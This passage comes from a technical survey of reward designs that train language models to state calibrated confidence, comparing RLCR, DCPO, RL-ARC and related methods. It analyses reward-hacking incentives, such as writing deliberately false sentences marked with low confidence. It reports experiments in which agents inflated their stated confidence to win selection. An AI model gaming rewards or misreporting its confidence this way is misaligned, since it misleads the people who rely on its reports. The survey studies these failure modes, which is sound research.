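RLCR lowered ECE on every test. It lowered accuracy on the programming tests and the AIME, but raised it on the other three maths tests. Average accuracy over the five maths tests was 56.5% with RLCR and 57.4% with the correctness reward.

The 7.2-point loss on AIME 2024 amounts to about two problems, since the test has only 30. Ma and colleagues sampled four answers to each problem. If all 120 answers were independent, the difference between the two models would have a standard error of about 6 points.

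RLCR's accuracy gap also depends on how the baseline is prompted. The correctness-trained model never had to state a confidence during training, and asking for one at test time lowered its accuracy. Without that request, it averaged 60.4% on the maths tests, which puts RLCR 3.9 points behind instead of 0.9.

The results for other models are more convincing than the AIME figure. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the 500 problems in MATH-500 fell from 36.3% to 28.8%, a loss of about two and a half standard errors. Qwen3-14B lost between 2.4 and 6.7 points on each of the five maths tests.

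### The gradient-conflict argument

Ma and colleagues explain the loss in accuracy with a proposition about a single question. Let R be 1 if a response is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let φ be the model's confidence in that response. The accuracy t is the average of R over all the responses the model might give, and c is the average of φ over the same responses. A calibration loss ℓ(c, t) measures the gap between c and t.

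They then compare two gradients, the direction of change that raises accuracy fastest and the one that improves calibration fastest. A suitably defined product of the two is positive if a small step towards one goal also helps the other, and negative if it hurts. Their result is

product = −(∂ℓ/∂c) · Cov(R, φ).

For an overconfident model, ∂ℓ/∂c is positive because more confidence widens the gap. The proposition assumes that right responses tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones, so the covariance is also positive. The product is then negative, because making right answers more common also makes confident answers more common when the model is already too confident.

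But this derivation treats the accuracy t inside the loss as fixed, even though the step being considered raises it. If t can vary as well, and the loss is the squared gap (c − t)², the product becomes

2(c − t) · [Var(R) − Cov(R, φ)].

The covariance equals Var(R) times the gap in average confidence between right and wrong responses. That gap is at most 1, and it equals 1 only if every right response has confidence 1 and every wrong one has confidence 0, in which case the model isn't overconfident. So for any overconfident model that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, the product is positive, and the conflict disappears.

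Suppose a model is right 40% of the time and states a confidence of 0.95 when it is right and 0.85 when it is wrong. Its average confidence is 0.89, which is 0.49 too high. If its accuracy rises to 50% and it still states the same confidence for right and wrong answers, its average confidence rises to 0.90, but the gap shrinks to 0.40. The proposition includes the 0.01 rise in confidence but not the 0.10 rise in accuracy.

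RLCR doesn't use this averaged loss anyway. It scores each response's confidence against that response's own label, and the corresponding product for the Brier term alone is

Var(R) · [average φ² over wrong responses − average (1 − φ)² over right ones].

In the example, the bracket is 0.72 − 0.0025, which is positive, so the two goals again align. They conflict when confidence is low. If the model states 0.3 for everything, the bracket is 0.09 − 0.49, which is negative. This creates an incentive to give up on hard questions, which RLCR's correctness reward outweighs.

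The proposition also applies poorly to written confidence. It treats the confidence of each complete response as fixed, so the model can lower its average confidence only by giving confident responses less often. But a model that writes its confidence after its answer can more easily keep the answer and write a lower number, which corrects the overconfidence without changing accuracy.

RLCR may still reduce accuracy in practice. The formulas assume that training can adjust the probability of each response separately, but a real network uses the same weights for every response and question. It also learns from a handful of samples at a time, so a reward that is right on average can still produce erratic updates. Ma and colleagues found that update sizes varied more under RLCR than under their own method, which supports erratic updates as a simpler explanation for any loss of accuracy.

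### How small differences in confidence disturb the answer

GRPO gives every token of a response the same advantage, so under RLCR the stated confidence affects how strongly the update reinforces the preceding reasoning.

If a model answers an easy question correctly eight times, stating 0.95 confidence in four answers and 0.99 in the other four, a correctness reward would score them all equally and produce no update. The RLCR rewards are 0.9975 and 0.9999, which become advantages of −1 and +1 after GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The update therefore pushes the model towards whatever reasoning happened to come before 0.99, as strongly as a correctness reward would if the other four answers were wrong.

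*Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) leaves out the division because it can amplify small differences in a Brier reward and make updates unstable. Damani and colleagues also left it out, and lost little accuracy on the kinds of question they trained on. But without the division, the model learns more slowly from its rare successes on hard questions, because at low stated confidence RLCR rewards a right answer only slightly more than a wrong one. The division would make those updates as large as they are under a correctness reward.

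The studies with the largest losses show signs of the division. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, RLCR pushed stated confidence towards the extremes, as GRPO did with forecasts of single events. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2026) includes the division in its description of GRPO. It reports that over 99% of an RLCR model's responses on AMC 2024 had a confidence in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale.

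### DCPO: separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

Ma and colleagues' remedy, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), keeps the two rewards apart:

1. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. It does this eight times for each question.
2. Each answer gets the ordinary correctness reward, and GRPO turns the eight rewards into advantages.
3. Each confidence gets a target halfway between the answer's own label and the accuracy of the whole group. The reward is minus the absolute difference between the confidence and this target.
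4. GRPO turns the confidence rewards into a separate set of advantages.
5. The update applies the first set only to the tokens of the reasoning and answer, and the second only to the tokens of the confidence.

If two of the eight answers are right, the group's accuracy is 0.25, so the target confidence is 0.625 for a right answer and 0.125 for a wrong one. A badly stated confidence no longer directly penalizes the reasoning before it. DCPO still divides both sets of advantages by the standard deviation, but any exaggerated confidence update now affects only the confidence tokens.

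On the five maths tests, DCPO averaged 60.8% accuracy with an ECE of 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for RLCR. This matches the correctness-trained model's 60.4% when nobody asked it for a confidence. Ma and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time:

| Version | Accuracy | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| Target uses only the group's accuracy | 60.5% | 0.209 |
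| Target uses only the answer's own label | 58.7% | 0.138 |
| No separation of the two rewards | 57.3% | 0.258 |
| Confidence not trained on the model's current responses | 56.3% | 0.223 |

Removing the separation between the rewards lowered accuracy by 3.5 points and doubled ECE to 0.258. But RLCR doesn't separate the rewards either, and its ECE was 0.139. The higher ECE may therefore be due as much to the absolute-error reward as to the lack of separation.

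The second and third rows are also odd because the target affects only the confidence tokens, so it shouldn't matter much for accuracy. Yet when Ma and colleagues varied the group's share of the target from 0 to 1, accuracy ranged from 58.7% to 61.1%. Either the confidence updates still affect the answers through the shared weights, or differences of two points are common by chance in experiments of this size.

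### What the group's accuracy changes

DCPO's absolute-error reward would push stated confidence to 0 or 1 if its targets were single labels. Mixing the group's accuracy into the targets reduces this distortion but doesn't remove it.

For a question that the model gets right 70% of the time, the targets are about 0.85 for right answers and 0.35 for wrong ones. If the model can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, it minimizes absolute error by stating the more common target, 0.85. This overstates its chances by 0.15, compared with 0.30 if it were trained on single labels. For a question it gets right 30% of the time, it does best by stating 0.15. Ma and colleagues prove that the best confidence equals the model's accuracy, but the proof assumes a strictly proper scoring rule, so it doesn't cover the reward they used.

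Using only the group's accuracy as the target would almost remove the distortion, because the target would be close to 0.7 for every answer to this question. The target would also be less noisy. At 50% accuracy, a single label has a standard deviation of 0.5, while the average of eight labels has a standard deviation of about 0.18. But right and wrong answers to the same question would have the same target, so the model would earn no extra reward for telling them apart.

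A squared penalty works better with the mixed target. Wang and colleagues use the same mixture in their supervised stage. They prove that under any strictly proper rule, the best single report for a question is still the model's true accuracy on it. But the mixture pulls the best report for an individual answer towards the question's average. If the model gets a question right half the time but can tell that one answer has a 90% chance of being right, the best report for that answer is about 0.73 with groups of eight. Answers stated at 0.73 would be right 90% of the time.

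### RL-ARC: a second confidence for the reasoning

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, published in October, keep a single reward for the whole response but add a second confidence. After its answer, the model states both how likely the answer is to be right, a, and how likely its reasoning is to be sound, r. The reward is RLCR's minus an extra penalty:

right answer: 0.4 · (a − r)²
wrong answer: 0.15 · r²

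A right answer therefore earns more if the two numbers agree, and a wrong one earns more if the model doubted its reasoning.

The extra penalty makes the reward slightly improper. If the answer has a 70% chance of being right, the expected reward is highest at about a = 0.67 and r = 0.58. The penalty always biases a towards underconfidence, by at most about 0.03, which hardly matters in practice. An honest attempt still has a higher expected reward than a deliberate error. But there are no labels for whether the reasoning was sound, so training only makes r a second, more cautious estimate of whether the answer is right.

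Lee and Lee trained three models on maths problems and averaged the results over six maths tests:

| Model | Accuracy, correctness reward | Accuracy, RLCR | Accuracy, RL-ARC | ECE, RLCR | ECE, RL-ARC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% | 54.8% | 56.5% | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.6% | 66.0% | 66.1% | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Llama-8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 59.5% | 52.1% | 56.7% | 0.29 | 0.25 |

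RL-ARC recovered most of the accuracy that RLCR lost with two of the models, and RLCR lost almost none with Qwen3-8B. The accuracy figures are averages that give each of the two 30-problem AIME tests as much weight as the 1,000 problems from Big-Math. For Qwen2.5-7B, RLCR lost about one point on Big-Math and gained about two on GSM8K, which has 1,319 problems. The whole drop in its average must therefore come from the other four tests, three of which have 40 problems or fewer.

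Lee and Lee also tried other weights for the two penalties with Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy ranged from 54.1% to 57.6% with no clear pattern. Two pairs of weights did worse than RLCR, and one did better than the correctness reward. RL-ARC's 1.7-point advantage over RLCR for this model could therefore be due to chance, though its 4.6-point advantage for the distilled Llama model is less likely to be.

### Why the studies disagree

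Two studies from September 2026 used the same model and training problems as Ma and colleagues, but their results conflict. Ni and colleagues found a larger loss than Ma and colleagues had. On the same five maths tests, the correctness-trained model averaged 63.8%, or 60.2% when asked for its confidence, while DCPO averaged 58.8% and RLCR 53.9%. Wang and colleagues found no loss. Over eight maths tests, the correctness-trained model averaged 64.2%, DCPO 64.7% and RLCR 65.3%. Ma and colleagues, who sampled four answers per problem, saw RLCR lose 7.2 points on AIME 2024, while Wang and colleagues, who sampled 32, saw it gain 6.6.

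*Scaling with Confidence* tested each model with three random seeds on much larger sets of questions, including MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. It found losses of one to two points. Together with the other models that Ma and colleagues trained, the results are:

| Study | Model | Tests | Correctness reward | RLCR | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 5 maths | 60.4% | 56.5% | −3.9 |
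| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 3 programming | 51.4% | 48.2% | −3.2 |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | 5 maths | 64.3% | 59.8% | −4.5 |
| Ma and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 5 maths | 14.1% | 10.6% | −3.5 |
| Ni and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 5 maths | 63.8% | 53.9% | −9.9 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 8 maths | 64.2% | 65.3% | +1.2 |
| *Scaling with Confidence* | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 3 mixed | 65.3% | 64.4% | −0.9 |
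| *Scaling with Confidence* | Llama-3.2-3B | 3 mixed | 48.9% | 46.7% | −2.2 |

Most studies found some loss of accuracy, so training with RLCR in the usual way seems more likely than not to lower accuracy slightly. But results for Qwen3-8B alone range from a gain of 1.2 points to a loss of 9.9, which suggests the training setup matters more than the reward.

Test size can't explain all of the changes in accuracy. In Ni and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on AMC 2023 fell from 85.8% to 63.5%. That test has only 40 problems, but the model answered each one ten times, and a 22-point drop is far too large to come from random variation in those answers. The drop could still be peculiar to one training run. On MATH-500, the same model lost only 0.4 points.

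One likely cause is that Wang and colleagues used a variant of GRPO that discards any group whose answers are all right or all wrong. In those groups, dividing by the standard deviation turns trivial differences in confidence into full-sized updates. Their description of GRPO still includes this division, so discarding these groups may have been enough to protect accuracy, though nobody has tested this directly.

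The limit on response length may also matter. Wang and colleagues allowed 8,192 tokens in training, compared with 3,000 in Ma and colleagues' experiments and 4,096 for RLCR in Ni and colleagues'. Under a tight limit, the model can run out of tokens on a long solution before stating its confidence, which would discourage the long reasoning that competition problems need. Wang and colleagues also started with a much stronger model, which solved 48% of AIME 2024 before any training, compared with 26% in Ma and colleagues' tests.

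The prompts also differ. Ni and colleagues' RLCR model wrote a separate analysis of its uncertainty after each answer, and the DCPO model didn't, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

RLCR has mostly not reduced accuracy outside the subject of training. In Ni and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on factual questions after maths training was 31.2% with RLCR and 31.1% without it, and Wang and colleagues found similarly little difference on general reasoning. In Lee and Lee's tests on other subjects, RLCR lowered accuracy by 1.6 points with Qwen2.5-7B but raised it by 3.8 with Qwen3-8B and 1.7 with the distilled Llama model.

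DCPO's advantage over RLCR is also uncertain. DCPO was more accurate in two of the three studies that compared them, but slightly less accurate in the third, by Wang and colleagues. In that study, it had a lower ECE on maths (0.122 against 0.145), but its confidence scores were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC of 0.78 against 0.82).

Ni and colleagues avoid the problem by training the model only for correctness, not confidence. They save its internal activations and a correctness label for each response, then train a separate small network to predict the labels from the activations, with the Brier score (squared error) as its loss. This second step doesn't update the model that writes the answers, so accuracy stayed at 63.8%. On the maths tests, the small network's predictions had an ECE of 0.096 and an AUROC of 0.90, both better than RLCR or DCPO. Training the small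 network took about 15 seconds. However, the method requires access to the model's activations, and the model still overstates its confidence as much as before.

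## Scoring several answers and long texts, 2024 to 2026

The methods so far give one confidence for one answer. But a doctor whose patient has a fever and is coughing up blood wants several possible diagnoses, and a short biography contains many claims that can each be right or wrong. The Brier score extends easily to both cases, because a program can score each probability separately and average the results. Getting a correctness label for every probability is harder.

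### Several answers in one reply

When RLCR models answer a question repeatedly, their confidences in rival answers can add up to more than 1. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, instead had the model consider the alternatives together and list K different answers, each with its own confidence. If zᵢ is the correctness label of answer i and qᵢ is its stated confidence, the reward is

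R = Σᵢ zᵢ − (1/K) Σᵢ (qᵢ − zᵢ)².

With K = 1, this is RLCR. In one example with K = 3, the model gave pulmonary embolism (0.45), pneumonia (0.35) and tuberculosis (0.20). The reference list of plausible diagnoses included pneumonia and tuberculosis but not pulmonary embolism, so the reward is 2 − (0.45² + 0.65² + 0.80²)/3 = 1.58.

The paper has no separate proof for lists, but the algebra for RLCR carries over. If answer i has probability pᵢ of being right, it adds

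pᵢ − [pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + (qᵢ − pᵢ)²]/K

to the expected reward. This is highest at qᵢ = pᵢ, and with an honest report it rises with pᵢ. The best reply therefore lists the K most likely answers with their true probabilities. The Brier penalty on each answer has a weight of only 1/K, well below the limit of 1 at which deliberate errors start to pay. With three answers, raising one answer's chance from 10% to 20% adds 0.077 to the expected reward, compared with 0.03 under RLCR.

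The guarantee covers each answer separately, not the list as a whole. If two answers each have a 50% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right could be anywhere from 50% to 100%. For questions with several right answers, Puri and colleagues calculate this chance as if the answers were independent, which gives 75%.

They trained Qwen3-8B on three tasks with K = 3. DDXPlus asks for diagnoses that fit a patient's symptoms. HotpotQA-Modified again withholds needed paragraphs, and each question has a single right answer. MBPP consists of short programming tasks, where different programs count as different answers. The table compares the lists with three separate samples from an ordinary RLCR model:

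| Task | Right answers per three, RLCR | Right answers per three, list | First answer right, RLCR | First answer right, list | ECE of first answer, RLCR | ECE of first answer, list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DDXPlus | 0.65 | 0.77 | 55% | 43% | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| HotpotQA-Modified | 0.22 | 0.27 | 17% | 19% | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| MBPP | 0.89 | 1.38 | 27% | 48% | 0.53 | 0.37 |

The lists contained more right answers on every task and used less than half as many tokens as three separate samples. On DDXPlus, however, the first diagnosis was right less often. Maximizing the reward doesn't require this drop in accuracy, since the best list includes the best single answer. One possible reason is that the model used about 510 tokens for all three diagnoses, barely more than the roughly 460 the RLCR model used for one.

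The near-perfect ECE on DDXPlus also shows only that the model's confidence matched its accuracy on average. Its confidence barely separated correct first diagnoses from wrong ones. The first answer's Brier score was 0.24, only slightly better than the 0.245 it would have scored by always stating its overall accuracy of 0.43.

On HotpotQA-Modified, the list model was much less well calibrated than the RLCR model. Puri and colleagues found that its three confidences tended to add up to 1, although the right answer was on only 27% of the lists. The totals can't all have been 1, because an ECE of 0.44 for whole lists means that they averaged at most about 0.71. Training withheld the format reward if the total exceeded 1, but only the Brier penalty discouraged totals that were too high within that limit. In the medical example, the confidences also add up to exactly 1, even though several diagnoses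 can be right at once.

### Scoring a text through its reader

A paragraph doesn't come with a list of claims to score. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, got around this by scoring the forecasts of someone who had read it:

1. A language model turns a trivia question into a request to write a paragraph about its subject.
2. The model in training writes the paragraph, with phrases such as "I estimate with 75% confidence".
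3. A reader sees the original question and the paragraph, and gives a probability to each possible answer, relying only on the paragraph.
4. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the right answer.

The logarithmic score is strictly proper, so the reward is highest when the paragraph leads the reader to the true probabilities. A paragraph that states a doubtful claim as fact leads to a bad forecast and a lower reward.

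The right answers came from the TriviaQA dataset. Human readers would have been too slow for training, so Band and colleagues replaced them with small models that imitated a larger model's forecasts. These models' probabilities didn't have to add up to 1, so a paragraph could gain about 0.01 in logarithmic score by raising all of them by 1%. To prevent this, the researchers subtracted a penalty of more than 0.01 for every 0.01 by which the total differed from 1.

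The experiments compared a calibrated version of Llama 2 7B with a version rewarded only for containing the right answer. On TriviaQA, a simulated reader's forecasts had an ECE of 0.108 with the calibrated model and 0.367 with the other, at similar accuracy (64.7% and 63.3%). With human readers, the figures were 0.116 and 0.404, so the improvement was not limited to the simulated reader used in training. Much of the improvement came before reinforcement learning, when the model was trained to imitate summaries of several sampled paragraphs. The wording of these summaries reflected how often each claim appeared in the samples, and imitating them was enough to bring ECE down to 0.166.

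Each paragraph is scored on one question, which the request largely gives away, and its other claims aren't directly checked. When Band and colleagues tested the model on biographies and checked every claim, its ECE was 0.266, compared with 0.601 for the other model, but much worse than on trivia. The calibrated model's claims were also right more often (46.8% against 39.9%), which the researchers attribute to its tendency to be less precise. In one biography, for example, it was "certain" that a racing-car designer had had a profound impact on Formula 1, a vague claim that is hard to get wrong.

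### A confidence for every sentence

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*, score the whole text. The model ends each sentence with a confidence from 0 to 10, and a fact-checking model grades the sentence from 0 to 10 using retrieved evidence. With both numbers divided by 10, a sentence with grade f and confidence c gets a score based on

f ln c + (1 − f) ln(1 − c),

and the reply's reward is the average over its sentences. The best confidence is the expected grade, which isn't quite a probability of being right. A 5 can mean that the sentence is half true, or that it is equally likely to be entirely true or entirely false.

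Zhang and colleagues tried two training methods. With GRPO, a frozen copy of the model checked the facts, because grading every sampled reply with GPT-4o would have cost too much. The other method, direct preference optimization (DPO), learns from pairs of a better and a worse reply. Both replies in a pair had the same sentences, but the better one used GPT-4o's grades as its confidences and the worse one used random wrong numbers.

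These are the results for Llama-3-8B when it rated fixed texts about a wide range of subjects. The last column is the rank correlation between confidence and grade:

| Method | Brier | ECE | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 0.108 | 0.060 | 0.09 |
| Imitation of graded texts | 0.091 | 0.152 | 0.51 |
| GRPO | 0.057 | 0.025 | 0.57 |
| DPO | 0.060 | 0.050 | 0.60 |
| LUQ, which compares several sampled texts | 0.145 | 0.215 | 0.57 |

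The trained models ranked sentences about as well as LUQ, but they were much better calibrated and about 20 times faster. GPT-4o graded the test and was also the judge used to train the DPO model. The GRPO model's result is more convincing because that model was trained with a different judge. On 312 sentences, GPT-4o's grades had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the average of two human raters.

A squared-error reward did worse than the logarithmic one, with an ECE of 0.087 and a Brier score of 0.070. The worse Brier score is odd, because the Brier score is itself a squared error. The two rules performed about equally well in the forecasting experiments with gpt-oss-120b, so the difference here may come from how the rewards were scaled, or from chance.

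The GRPO version also rewards the model for its choice of sentences, so the model can again gain by writing false sentences on purpose and giving them low confidence. The published code adds a bonus for factual sentences, but it is too small to prevent this. An obviously false sentence with a confidence of 0 earns about 31.6 points. A sentence with a 90% chance of being entirely true, and otherwise entirely false, earns only 30.9 on average with a matching confidence of 9. It would need about a 95% chance of being true to earn more than the false sentence.

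The model didn't exploit this. Its average factuality was 0.73 after GRPO and 0.72 before any training, and its replies were about as long as before. GRPO can reinforce only what the model writes during training, and an ordinary model rarely writes an obvious falsehood and marks it 0. Longer training might make the exploit more likely. The DPO version avoids the problem because both replies in each pair contain the same sentences.

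Averaging over sentences also rewards padding, since an extra sentence that is certainly true raises the average. *SAVOR* (Ding, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) averages in the same way for a model that describes images. The model gives a confidence for each phrase that names an object, attribute, count or spatial relation, and a Brier penalty compares these confidences with labels from image annotations, object tags, text recognition or simple heuristics. The reward also includes a correctness term and a full-weight Brier penalty for the whole answer. The phrase penalty has a weight of only 0.2, so padding adds little to the reward.

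### Using the answer's own probability

If the possible answers form a short list, the model doesn't need to write out a probability, because it already computes one for each option. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that decides, for example, which office should handle a letter from a court. It outputs the probabilities of all the offices in one step, without writing any text.

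A simple reward can calibrate such a model. Let pₐ be the probability of option a, and let cₐ be 1 if that option is right and 0 if it isn't. The model picks an option at random according to its probabilities and gets the reward cₐ − pₐ. Since pₐ∇log pₐ = ∇pₐ, the average update is

E[(cₐ − pₐ)∇log pₐ] = Σₐ pₐ(cₐ − pₐ)∇log pₐ = Σₐ (cₐ − pₐ)∇pₐ
= −½ ∇ Σₐ (pₐ − cₐ)².

The last sum is Brier's original score for one occasion, so the average update is half the negative gradient of that score. Antunes and colleagues credit this observation to the developer of eve-rlcd, an open-source decision model.

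Suppose the model gives office A a probability of 0.7 and office B 0.3. If A is right 70% of the time, the average reward is 0 for either choice, and the probabilities don't change. If A is right only half the time, the average reward is −0.2 for choosing A and +0.2 for choosing B, so training moves probability from A to B. A plain correctness reward would instead keep raising the probability of whichever office is right more often until it reached 1.

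The sampled reward is useful when the outcome is known for only one option. For example, if a letter goes to the wrong office, the complaint shows that this office was wrong, but not which one was right. If the right option is known, computing the Brier score over all options, as ConfTuner's loss does, avoids the noise from sampling. Antunes and colleagues train their own model this way and add a logarithmic score.

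The identity applies only to a fixed set of options. In free text, "French", "He was French" and "France" may all express the same answer, so the probability of one exact wording is a poor estimate of the probability of the answer.

### Agreement among sampled answers

*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) handles different wordings by sampling several answers and grouping those with the same meaning. Confidence is 1 if all the samples mean the same thing, 0.5 if they split evenly between two meanings, and lower if they scatter further.

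Training still uses correctness labels. In addition to the correctness reward, a right answer receives a reward equal to the share of the other samples that agree with it, and a wrong answer receives one equal to the share that disagree. This agreement reward starts with a lower weight than the correctness reward and ends with a higher one. It is meant to make right answers agree with each other and wrong answers differ, so that agreement indicates correctness.

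The agreement reward is linear, however, and has the same weakness as absolute error. Suppose both rewards have equal weight, and the model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model gives that answer every time, it earns 2 when right and 0 when wrong, or 1.2 on average. If it gives a different wrong answer each time, it earns 1. It therefore does best by always giving the same answer, which makes it look certain. If its best answer has only a 40% chance of being right, repeating it earns 0.8 on average, so the model does better by giving a different wrong answer each time.

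Calibration still improved in practice. For Llama-3.1-8B, average ECE over four question-answering datasets was 0.108, compared with 0.163 for RLCR's stated confidence, and AUROC was 0.83, compared with 0.70. But all three models tested were less accurate on HotpotQA, the training dataset, than with the correctness reward alone, by 1.1, 0.8 and 3.8 points. The incentive to scatter may explain some of this loss. The method also needs several samples per question to produce a confidence, while RLCR needs one.

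### The cost in labels

RLCR needs one correctness label per reply, and a program can usually supply it. Most of these extensions need more:

| Method | Labels needed | Who supplies them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Puri and colleagues | One for each answer on the list | Reference answers or unit tests |
| Band and colleagues | One for each paragraph | Reference answers, applied to an artificial reader's forecast |
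| Zhang and colleagues | One for each sentence | GPT-4o or a frozen copy of the model, with retrieved evidence |
| Ding and colleagues | One for each phrase about the image, and one for the whole answer | Annotations and automatic tools for phrases, reference answers for most whole answers |
| Antunes and colleagues | One for each decision | Mostly the code that generated the synthetic examples |
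| Yu and colleagues | One for each sampled answer, plus a comparison of every pair | Reference answers, with text matching or a language model to judge meaning |

A typical LoVeC reply has about six sentences, so a group of eight replies to one question needs about 48 grades, compared with eight labels under RLCR. Paying people to check that many claims throughout training is impractical, so another model usually grades them. The trained model then learns to give confidence scores that predict the grader's verdicts, including its mistakes. The choice of grader matters even when it can look up evidence. When Zhang and colleagues used Llama-3-8B instead of GPT-4o to grade the DPO training texts, ECE rose from 0.050 to 0.098.

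## Training when correctness labels are few, late or wrong

A Brier reward teaches a model to predict its correctness labels, so it depends on having enough of them and on their being right. For competition maths, a program supplies them at almost no cost. Elsewhere, developers run into four problems:

- Only an expert can check the answer, and experts are expensive.
- The outcome arrives months after the model answers, as with a patient's recovery or a lawsuit.
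- The judge makes mistakes, whether it is a person, a program or another model.
- Labels exist only for some questions, usually the easier ones.

*Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation* (2026) calls labelled data the bottleneck in training after pretraining, because each example needs a checkable problem and a grader whose errors won't corrupt the reward. OpenAI had 262 physicians write marking criteria for the 5,000 conversations in HealthBench, a 2025 test of medical advice. For CUAD, a 2021 dataset of 510 commercial contracts, Hendrycks and colleagues collected about 13,000 labels and valued the work at over $2 million, or roughly $150 a label.

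If each response takes five minutes to label, experts would need about 53,000 hours to label RLCR's 640,000 HotpotQA responses, but only about 170 hours for the 2,000 that ConfTuner used to train stated confidence alone. When labels are expensive, keeping the answers fixed and training only the confidence therefore saves far more labeling time than any of the statistical methods below.

### Checking a random share of the answers

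Suppose experts check a random share e of the answers. Each checked answer gets its usual reward F divided by e, and each unchecked answer gets 0. The average reward is e × F/e = F, the same as if experts had checked everything, so the honest report is still the best one. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, use this scheme to score AI agents that compete for a coordinator's attention. They show that the variance of the reward becomes

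E[F²]/e − (E[F])².

Here is the calculation for the RLCR reward, when an answer has a 60% chance of being right and the model states 0.6:

| Share checked | Right and checked | Wrong and checked | Unchecked | Average | Variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0.84 | −0.36 | – | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 5% | 16.8 | −7.2 | 0 | 0.36 | 9.37 |

Checking only a random 5% of answers raises the variance of the reward 27-fold. To estimate the average reward as precisely as before, the developer needs 27 times as many answers, and checking 5% of those takes about 1.4 times as many labels as checking every answer in the original set. Random checks spread the experts' time over more questions without getting more information from each label.

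In Zhou and colleagues' tests, checking 10% of reports instead of all of them multiplied the variance by 15.4 in web search and by 30.1 in database diagnosis. In over half of the rounds, none of the six agents was checked. The researchers held the reports fixed and redrew only the selection of which to check, so the experiment doesn't show how well a model would learn from such rewards.

GRPO would probably make learning harder. If 5% of answers are checked and each group has eight answers, 66% of groups contain no checked answer, and most of the others contain exactly one. If GRPO divides by the standard deviation, that one answer gets an advantage of +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, at any stated confidence above 0, so the Brier part of the reward has no effect. It is better to check all eight answers to 5% of the questions and ignore the rest, which amounts to ordinary training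 on a smaller dataset.

Unchecked answers can still be useful if a cheap judge scores them. Let g be the reward based on that judge's verdict. Every answer gets g, and a checked answer also gets (F − g)/e. The two g terms cancel on average, so the expected reward is again F, however bad the judge is. A good judge reduces the variance; in the example above, one that disagrees with the experts on 10% of answers cuts it from 9.4 to 3.1. *Optimal Expert Annotation for Evaluating Sequential Decision Policies from Text Records* (2026) also combines plentiful machine-made labels with a few expert ones, and works out which records the experts should annotate.

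*MemReward* (2026) fills in the missing rewards without such a correction, by training a network to predict the reward of an unlabelled response from similar labelled ones. With 20% of the labels, the trained model scored 2.10 points below one trained with all of them, and with 70% the gap was 0.48. Randomly flipping 30% of the predicted rewards lowered the score by only 0.72 points. But these scores measure how good the answers are, and a predictor that consistently overestimated rewards could inflate stated confidence without lowering them much.

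Experts can be more likely to check some answers than others. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) looks for the subset of answers whose labels would most improve the model, and gives the example of drug discovery, where a model proposes many candidates but testing each one is expensive. For a Brier reward, targeted checking is safe if every answer has a known chance of selection above zero and the developer divides the score of each checked answer by that chance. Checking only answers the model doubts breaks the first condition, because its confident answers have no chance of selection.

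*Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation* recommends using scarce labels to train a larger model with reinforcement learning, then training the small model to imitate it. The large model has to be trained first, because a small model that imitated it before that training did worse than one trained directly.

### Why unchecked reports can't be taken at face value

The scheme above gives no reward for unchecked answers. Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, study a case where that isn't acceptable. Students take an exam at home and report their own scores. The teacher can retest only some of them, and must give the others at least the grade they reported. Applying a proper scoring rule to only some of the students then no longer makes honest reporting their best strategy.

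Let t be a student's true expected score, x the reported score and s the result of a retest. A retested student gets 2sx − x², which rewards honesty just as the Brier score does. Everyone else gets x plus a constant. If the teacher retests a share e, the expected grade is highest at

x = t + (1 − e)/(2e).

If the teacher retests half the students, everyone gains by adding 0.5 to their true score, up to the maximum of 1. At 5%, everyone claims 1. Meir and colleagues also let the chance of a retest vary with the reported score, and prove that honest reporting is the best strategy under this scheme only if the teacher retests everyone. A developer would create the same problem by rewarding unchecked answers as if they were as good as the model says.

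Their solution is to design the two grades together. In the simplest version, a student who reports x faces a retest with probability x. The grade is x + 1/4 without a retest and 2s − 3/4 with one. Neither grade is a proper score, but the average is

(1 − x)(x + 1/4) + x(2t − 3/4) = 1/4 + t² − (x − t)²,

which is highest at x = t. If ability is spread evenly, this means retesting half the class. A variant with a tenth of the retests brings that down to 5%, but a retested student then gets 20s − 99.75. Even a perfect retest earns −79.75, and much higher grades for everyone else balance this on average. Fewer checks again mean larger swings in the reward.

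Random checks also don't stop a model from exaggerating if confidence brings it another benefit. Zhou and colleagues told language-model agents that the two most confident of six would be selected and benefit from it. Average confidence rose by 0.218 compared with simply asking again, and 95.8% of the agents below the cut-off raised their report enough to cross it. When the payoff also included a Brier score, average confidence rose by only 0.070, but 51.6% still crossed the cut-off. These results fit the theory of approval cut-offs.

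### What a mistaken judge teaches

Suppose a judge passes 20% of wrong answers and fails 5% of right ones. If half of the model's answers are right, the judge passes

0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.575

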